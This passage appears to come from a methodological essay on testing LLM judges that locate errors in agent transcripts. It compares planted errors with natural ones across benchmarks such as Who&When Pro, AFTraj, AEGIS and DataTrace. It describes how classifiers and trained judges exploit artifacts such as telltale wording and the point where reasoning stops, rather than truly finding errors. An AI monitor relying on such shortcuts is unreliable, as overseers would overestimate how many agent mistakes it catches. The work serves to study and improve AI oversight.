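The curve can therefore slope even if position has no effect on any kind of error. Agents usually identify the patient early and report values at the end, so wrong-patient errors will tend to come first. Suppose a panel of judges finds 100% of wrong-patient errors and 35% of misreported values, as in Ghafouri's totals, and that these rates are the same throughout the transcript. If 80% of early errors are wrong patients, 80% of late errors are misreported values, and the rest are the other kind, recall is 87% early and 48% late, and the judges would appear to overlook the end of the transcript.

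Using a single kind of error avoids this, but the curve may not apply to other kinds. To catch a garbled message, the judge has to notice a particular step, while for a wrong refund it must also connect that step with the policy, and padding between the two could make this harder. A judge might therefore have a flat curve for garbled messages and a steep one for wrong refunds. An experimenter should plant both kinds at the same depths and report them separately.

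The effect of transcript length is hard to compare across kinds of error when judges detect some kinds more often to begin with. Suppose that, in longer transcripts, recall falls from 100% to 80% for wrong patients and from 35% to 28% for misreported values. Judges lose a fifth of their detections in both cases, but recall drops by 20 points in the first and only 7 in the second. Whether length appears to affect both kinds equally depends on the measure, so the analysis plan should specify in advance whether to compare points or proportions.

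Testing several kinds of error also takes many more trials. Detecting a 10-point drop for one kind takes about 580 independent trials. Showing that the drop is 10 points larger for one kind than for another takes about 2,300, because it needs four cells instead of two and about twice as many trials per cell.

Even the depth of an omission is ambiguous. An agent that never reads the returns policy could have read it at any point before the refund. An experimenter could use the depth of the refund, where the omission starts to matter, or the depth where the deleted step used to be. In an 80-step log, those two places could be 70 steps apart. Neither the Python test nor the test on long answers planted a skipped step or a missing fact, so their curves can't show whether judges miss more omissions as transcripts get longer.

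## How closely do planted errors resemble the errors agents make?

Data on how detection varies with transcript length or error depth is useful to a developer only if the same pattern holds for errors that agents make on their own. Planted errors can resemble natural ones in three ways. They can look the same, so that readers can't tell from the text which errors were planted. They can include the same mix of error types at the same depths. And ranking judges by how well they detect planted errors can give the same order as ranking them on natural ones.

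A set of planted errors can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an experimenter copies a wrong refund amount from a real support log into 100 others. Each copy looks natural, but if the shop's agents mostly forget to send the return label, the set has the wrong proportions of error types. Using the set to compare judges may also produce the wrong ranking, since a judge that is good at checking amounts may be poor at noticing a missing label.

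### Earlier comparisons with real bugs

Software engineers have asked the same question about mutants, which are copies of a program with one small planted fault. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, René Just and colleagues (2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults from five Java programs. Tests that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real fault, even when they ran no more of the code. The coupling effect held for 73% of the real faults when the researchers used common kinds of mutant. Some of the remaining faults were not coupled to mutants because no small edit resembled them.

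OpenAI researchers made a similar comparison for a language model in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). They paid people to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model called CriticGPT to point them out. They also tested critiques of code with natural bugs, and reviewers preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of those cases. This suggests that practice on planted bugs can help with natural ones. But the 63% doesn't measure how often the model detects natural bugs, because reviewers may like a critique for reasons other than the bug it finds.

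### How wording gives an edit away

A program can sometimes find a planted error without understanding the log. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, from October 2026, showed this on Who&When Pro, which succeeds Who&When and contains planted errors. One part of Who&When Pro has 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. Each log has 30 steps and one planted error.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in each step, with more weight on the rarer ones. It scored each step separately and picked the one with the highest score. On tasks it had not seen in training, it picked the faulty step in all 311 logs. GPT-4.1 read each log in full and picked the faulty step in 58.8%.

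The classifier got most of its signal from the agent's written reasoning, and its accuracy fell to 21.2% without that text. Words such as "already", "now" and "keeps" pointed to a faulty step, while "examine" and "open" pointed to a sound one. An agent looking for an object normally writes about where to search next. Who&When Pro planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and the agent then often wrote a different kind of reasoning. In one log, it argued that a CD can stand in for a mobile phone because both are small handheld media devices. In 46 of the 53 logs where the planted error was a loop, the agent's reasoning at that step began with the words "Repetitive loop".

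Removing such stock phrases lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 98.4%. When another model reworded the faulty step, the classifier still found it in 273 of 285 logs. It also found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 logs from a second agent system, smolagents.

These results don't prove that the errors look artificial, because an agent that really confused a CD with a phone might write much the same sentence. The audit cannot distinguish a plainly stated mistake from traces of the editing. Either way, the error is recognisable from one step, so a high score on these logs is poor evidence that a judge can find errors that require comparing steps, such as a refund that contradicts the returns policy.

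Planting had also left a trace unrelated to wording. After the faulty step, the ALFAgent logs contain no more reasoning, because the agent's resumed steps came without any. Picking the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs. To learn whether judges relied on this, the researchers filled the empty places with plausible reasoning about the task and left the error where it was:

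| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Accuracy with reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, not trained on these logs | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on these logs (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on these logs (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

In training, the smaller Qwen model learned to use the point where the reasoning stopped, and little else that helped it find errors. Judges without this training relied on the stopping point much less. They also gained nothing from the wording that gave the errors away, since rewording the faulty step barely changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4.1 did worse on logs with an explicit mention of a loop, finding 8 of 53 errors there and 175 of 257 elsewhere. A loop covers several steps, so GPT-4.1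 may have picked a different step in the loop.

When Yu, Li and colleagues asked expert labellers to separate planted errors from natural ones, they did no better than guessing. A word classifier trained on hundreds of logs can still detect small differences in how often a word occurs, which no one would notice in a single log.

### Planted and natural failures rank judges differently

*Auditing Failure Attribution* compares planted and natural errors most directly on AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. The benchmark's test set has 163 failed runs, 108 with planted errors and 55 with natural ones. A judge reads each run one turn at a time, reporting after each turn whether an error has occurred and, if so, where. Only the first error it reports counts, and the judge must place that error at the labelled turn to be correct.

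The researchers compared four language models with two trained classifiers. One classifier uses only the words of the current turn. The other, called Probe, reads the internal activations of Qwen3 8B after the model has processed the run so far.

| Method | Natural errors (55) | Planted errors (108) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
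| Word classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.2% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.9% | 26.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier each give 82 correct answers, but both are right in only 36 cases. GPT-4.1 is 34.5 percentage points better on natural errors and 17.6 points worse on planted ones. These differences happen to cancel with this test set's mix of natural and planted errors.

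Probe comes first for a similar reason. If planted errors make up a share w of the test, its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in percentage points is

13.9w − 23.6(1 − w).

Probe leads DeepSeek only if planted errors make up more than 63.0% of all errors, and in this test they make up 66.3%. With equal numbers of planted and natural errors, DeepSeek would lead by 4.9 points. In a working system, where all errors are natural, Probe would rank fifth of the six.

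Even with the published mix, Probe leads DeepSeek by only two runs, 101 to 99. The 95% interval for the difference extends from Probe being 8.0 points behind to 10.6 points ahead. Its lead comes entirely from the 42 runs that a program gets right by always naming the fourth turn. Probe and DeepSeek are level on the other 121 runs.

The planted errors also exaggerate how much the four language models differ. Their scores range from 27% to 64% on planted errors, but only from 51% to 58% on natural ones. Someone who tested only planted errors might have concluded that DeepSeek was more than twice as good as Qwen3 32B. With 55 natural failures, each score on natural errors has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the test can't establish which model is best at finding them.

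The classifiers may do badly on natural errors partly because their training runs included only 217 natural failures, compared with 421 planted ones. A similar word classifier trained on natural failures alone found 58.1% of them, which shows that natural errors can have giveaways too. That figure isn't comparable with the 20.0% in the table, because this classifier picked the most suspicious turn of a run already known to have failed and did not have to raise an alarm at the right moment.

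A turn's wording seems to add information beyond its other features only when the error is planted. On the same task, a classifier that used only a turn's speaker role, position, length and formatting found 63.1% of the natural errors, slightly more than the word classifier. It found only 44.6% of the planted errors, while the word classifier found 64.2%.

### How much the subject area explains

All the coding failures in this test are planted, and most of the natural failures come from agent tasks. A classifier that was good at coding and bad at agent tasks would appear to be good at planted errors and bad at natural ones. The published percentages make it possible to work out how many errors each method found in every subject:

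| Method | Planted, coding (37) | Planted, maths (49) | Natural, maths (9) | Planted, agent tasks (22) | Natural, agent tasks (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 24 | 39 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Probe | 35 | 39 | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 29 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 | 39 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Within agent tasks, the word classifier found 36% of the planted errors and 24% of the natural ones. This 12.5-point gap is much smaller than the 45.7-point gap in the whole test, so subject area could account for most of the larger gap. With so few runs, the gap within agent tasks could be due to chance (95% interval −11.6 to 36.8 points).

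It accounts for less in mathematics, where both classifiers found 39 of the 49 planted errors and none of the nine natural ones. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on planted and natural errors. But nine is a small sample, and the classifiers may have had few natural maths errors to learn from, since at most 66 of the 386 natural failures in the full AFTraj collection are from outside agent tasks.

Subject area does not explain why the language models beat the classifiers on natural errors. On the 46 natural failures in agent tasks, GPT-4.1 found 25 and the word classifier found 11. So there is good evidence that tests with planted errors overstate how well methods that depend on wording detect natural errors. The evidence that planted errors are easier in general is weaker, since they were slightly harder for GPT-4.1 in this test.

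### Planted errors can have different kinds and positions

Experimenters usually plant each kind of error about equally often, so that every kind has enough examples. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted 24,843 errors of 14 kinds in the runs of multi-agent systems, and each kind makes up 6% to 9% of the total. They took the kinds from a study of natural failures, so the kinds are realistic even if the proportions are not. Ghafouri found skipped laboratory checks in the unmodified runs of medical agents, so at least one of her planted errors also occurs naturally.

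Selection also changes the mix of errors, because Kong and colleagues used only runs that failed after they had planted the errors. In one multi-agent system, 76.5% of the attempts led to a failure, and in another only 34.1% did. The set therefore leaves out errors that the agents corrected or ignored. Those errors matter to a developer who wants to know whether a judge detects mistakes before they cause harm.

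Planted errors can also end up in unusual places. The natural errors in Who&When tend to come early, but 56% of those planted in Who&When Pro's Magentic-One logs are in the last step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that always naming the last or second-to-last step, depending on the agent system, is right 51.4% of the time across all the text logs of Who&When Pro. On logs from two agents that analyse video, always naming the last step was more accurate than GPT-4.1 (63.3% against 59.8%). A judge that did badly on late errors would score much lower on such a set than on the natural failures.

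In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) measured how much planted faults differ from real incidents. They tested agents that diagnose data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. In one example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million, and the agent has to trace the difference to a table that supplied the previous day's exchange rates. The agents inspect the system themselves rather than read a transcript, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

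For real incidents, Kwok and colleagues used faults that programmers had reported and later fixed. They compared the kinds of fault by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares of each kind:

distance = ½ × Σ |planted share − real share|.

The distance between the two sets is 0 if their proportions are identical and 1 if they have no categories in common. For kinds of fault it was 1.0, as almost all the real incidents were mistakes in the logic of a query, whereas the planted faults were mostly structural, such as duplicate keys. For symptoms it was 0.67, because the real incidents rarely caused a visible error message. The two sets also differed in the number of steps between fault and symptom.

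Even so, the models ranked in the same order on both. The first comparison used only ten real incidents, which each model attempted twice. A second comparison used 40 real incidents and three newer models.

| Real incidents | Model | Planted faults located | Real faults located |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| 10 | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| 10 | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| 40 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
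| 40 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| 40 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

Three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and in both comparisons one time in 36. But each group includes models of very different ability, and a much stronger model is likely to score higher on almost any set of faults, so the matching order is weak evidence that the planted faults test the same skill as the real ones.

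The scores themselves were very different on planted faults and real incidents. Based on its results on the planted faults, a developer would expect DeepSeek V4 Flash to diagnose about four in ten real incidents, but it diagnosed two of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the real incidents than on the planted faults. In the second comparison, the planted faults also came from a wider range of systems than the real ones, which could explain part of the difference. A ranking from planted errors may be enough for choosing a judge, but a developer who wants to know how many errors the judge will miss needs to measure its recall on natural errors.

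### Similar text does not mean equal difficulty

Kong and colleagues argue in detail that their planted errors look natural. They compared their runs with two collections of natural failures, MAST and Who&When, using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They first removed features that could identify a collection, such as file paths and timestamps. They then averaged the lists in each collection and measured how far apart the averages were.

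As a group, the planted runs resemble the natural ones about as much as the two natural collections resemble each other. The planted runs were a distance of 0.398 from one natural collection and 0.521 from the other, and the natural collections were 0.490 apart. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for separate clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.11.

Embedding similarity provides useful evidence about the runs as a whole, but little evidence about the errors. Changing the refund from $68.00 to $80.00 puts an error in the refund log but would barely alter the log's embedding. If embeddings can't separate a faulty log from a sound one, they also can't show whether a planted error is as hard to find as a natural one.

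Overlapping clusters do not rule out giveaways either, because two sets of logs could overlap almost completely and still differ in one word that appears in every planted error. A better test would train a classifier to separate planted errors from natural ones, using only the faulty steps from the same tasks and agents. If the classifier did no better than chance on new tasks, that would be much stronger evidence that the two kinds of error look alike.

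Kong and colleagues also had three experts name the type of error in 100 planted runs without seeing the intended labels. The experts agreed well with each other (kappa 0.85) and with the labels (0.81). Agreement on the natural failures in MAST was similar, at 0.88. So when experts know that a run has failed, they can recognise planted errors about as well as natural ones. This check does not measure how easily a judge would notice planted errors without knowing whether the run had failed.

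The same paper contains a more direct test, because it scores eight large language models on both the planted failures and Who&When. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out at 0.83 for naming the faulty agents, but only 0.31 for naming both the agent and the type of error. The second figure may be low partly because Who&When describes its errors in free text, so Gemini 2.5 Flash had to assign the types.

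The first figure may be less impressive than it looks, because blaming many agents can raise the score for naming them. On Aegis data, *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that a rule that blames every agent gets an F1 score of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer counts only if it names exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and the rule scores 1.5%. Models that tend to blame many agents could therefore score well on both planted and natural failures without being good at finding errors.

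Training results give a further reason for doubt. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned several models on planted errors and tested them on both sets:

| Model | Planted failures, before → after training | Natural failures, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28% → 60% | 41% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% → 77% | 50% → 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% → 65% | 28% → 45% |

The figures are F1 scores for naming the faulty agents. All three models improved greatly on planted failures, but only Qwen3 8B improved much on natural ones. After two passes through the training data, further training kept raising scores on planted failures but lowered them on natural ones. The researchers suspect the models had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data.

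### Errors that match but are still missed

Planted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones even when the two are nearly identical. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found this when they tried to teach small models to notice their own mistakes in multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

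The researchers first trained models on correct solutions and studied their mistakes. They then wrote a program to plant similar ones. For multiplication, the program might skip a carry or replace one digit with another. They trained new models on solutions in which a planted mistake was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. For testing, they cut a solution just after an error and checked whether the model recognised the error in its next step.

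Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and ran the program 10,000 times at the place where each error occurred. The program reproduced between 95% and 99% of the natural errors at least once. This test is lenient, because an error that the program produced only once in 10,000 runs would count as a match. But for about 70% of the Qwen model's errors, the program produced the exact error in more than 15% of runs.

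Recognition still fell sharply on natural errors:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models did not always correct the errors they recognised. In multiplication, the Qwen model corrected 99% of the planted errors but 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time. The training raised the share of correct final answers by less than five percentage points in multiplication and by about ten points in Sudoku for two of the three models.

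Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in ways the planted ones did not reproduce. One likely difference is position. For the matching test, they planted errors exactly where a model had gone wrong, but for training they chose positions at random. A model can usually do the step at a random position correctly, so it can recognise a wrong result there. Natural errors occur at steps a model gets wrong, and another model with the same weakness will find the wrong result plausible.

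The same could happen when a judge comes from the same family as the agent. If the agent overlooks restocking fees, a related judge may overlook them too, whereas an experimenter who plants errors at random will mostly choose steps that the judge understands well. The planted errors would then overstate the judge's recall. This is an inference from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters that continued a solution as if they had written it. The researchers checked the match only for multiplication, so the largest drop, in Sudoku, may reflect a worse match.

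Having a language model write the errors may not make them more realistic. In early trials, Wu and colleagues found that such errors often looked unnatural or came with an admission that they were mistakes. Careful instructions might prevent this, but in their experience, writing those instructions became much like writing the program.

### Planted and natural misunderstandings in one game

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, used planted and natural errors in versions of the same dialogue game. An assistant asks questions to work out what a user wants, such as a particular flight. After each answer, it records the user's requirement and rules out the options that don't meet it. If the user says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", it excludes the right flight and will eventually propose a wrong one. When the user rejects the proposal,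 the task is to find the record that caused the failure.

Their method, LOCI, gives each possible target x a probability b(x), based on how well it fits the assistant's records and the rejection. The suspicion attached to a record is then

suspicion = Σ b(x) over all targets x that the record rules out.

Under the formula, a record is suspicious if it excludes targets that are otherwise likely. The formula depends only on which targets a record excludes, so odd wording cannot reveal a planted error, though it could in the ALFAgent logs.

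In the controlled version, the assistant chose from a fixed set of yes-or-no questions and the experimenters planted the errors. At the highest error rate, LOCI ranked a wrong record first in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In the free-form version, a language model asked its own questions and misread some of the answers. Morosini and colleagues measured how many more turns the assistant in this version needed to reach the right answer after a failure. Using LOCI to decide which records to check or delete reduced the number of extra turns by 46 to 79%, depending on the subject, compared with the best alternative.

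LOCI therefore beat the alternatives with both planted and natural errors, and that agreement is what matters for choosing a method. The two results don't show whether natural misunderstandings were harder to locate, because they use different measures, and recovery also depends on what the assistant does after finding the error. Reporting how often LOCI put a wrong record first in the free-form games would allow a direct comparison.

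### Checks that an experimenter can make

The simplest check is to train a word classifier on single steps from tasks outside the test set, then count how many planted errors it finds. A second program should use only the step's position. If either does nearly as well as the judges, the planted errors have a giveaway, and the experimenter can report the judges' accuracy on the errors that program missed. In AFTraj, GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the word classifier missed, so it clearly had some other way of finding them. In the ALFAgent logs, the classifier missed no errors, so testing the judges this way would require new logs or an edit that removes the giveaway.

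Experimenters who test judges on both planted and natural errors should report the results for each separately, because a combined score depends on how many of each they happened to include. When one judge does better on planted errors and another does better on natural errors, it is also worth reporting the mix at which they would tie, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* does for Probe and DeepSeek. Experimenters also need to report results by subject, because the effect of an error's source may be hard to separate from the effect of its subject.

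A fair comparison of planted and natural errors needs both kinds at similar depths in logs of similar length. An experimenter might compare a natural error 30% of the way through an 80-step log with planted errors 20 to 40% of the way through logs of 70 to 90 steps, from the same agent and kind of task. If planted errors are mostly late and natural ones mostly early, this matching will leave out many of both. Without matching, a difference in recall could be due to position alone.

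Natural errors also have no clean parent, meaning an otherwise identical transcript without the error. The closest substitute is a successful run of the same task that a person has checked step by step. That run differs from the faulty one in more than the error, so the comparison is less exact.

Detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in recall between planted and natural errors takes about 290 independent errors of each kind, assuming the rates used earlier to compare two cells of a grid. AFTraj's test has 55 natural errors, and the larger *DataTrace* comparison has 40. Samples of this size can reveal a large drop in performance, like those of the word classifier and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but they are too small to show that a judge finds planted and natural errors equally often.
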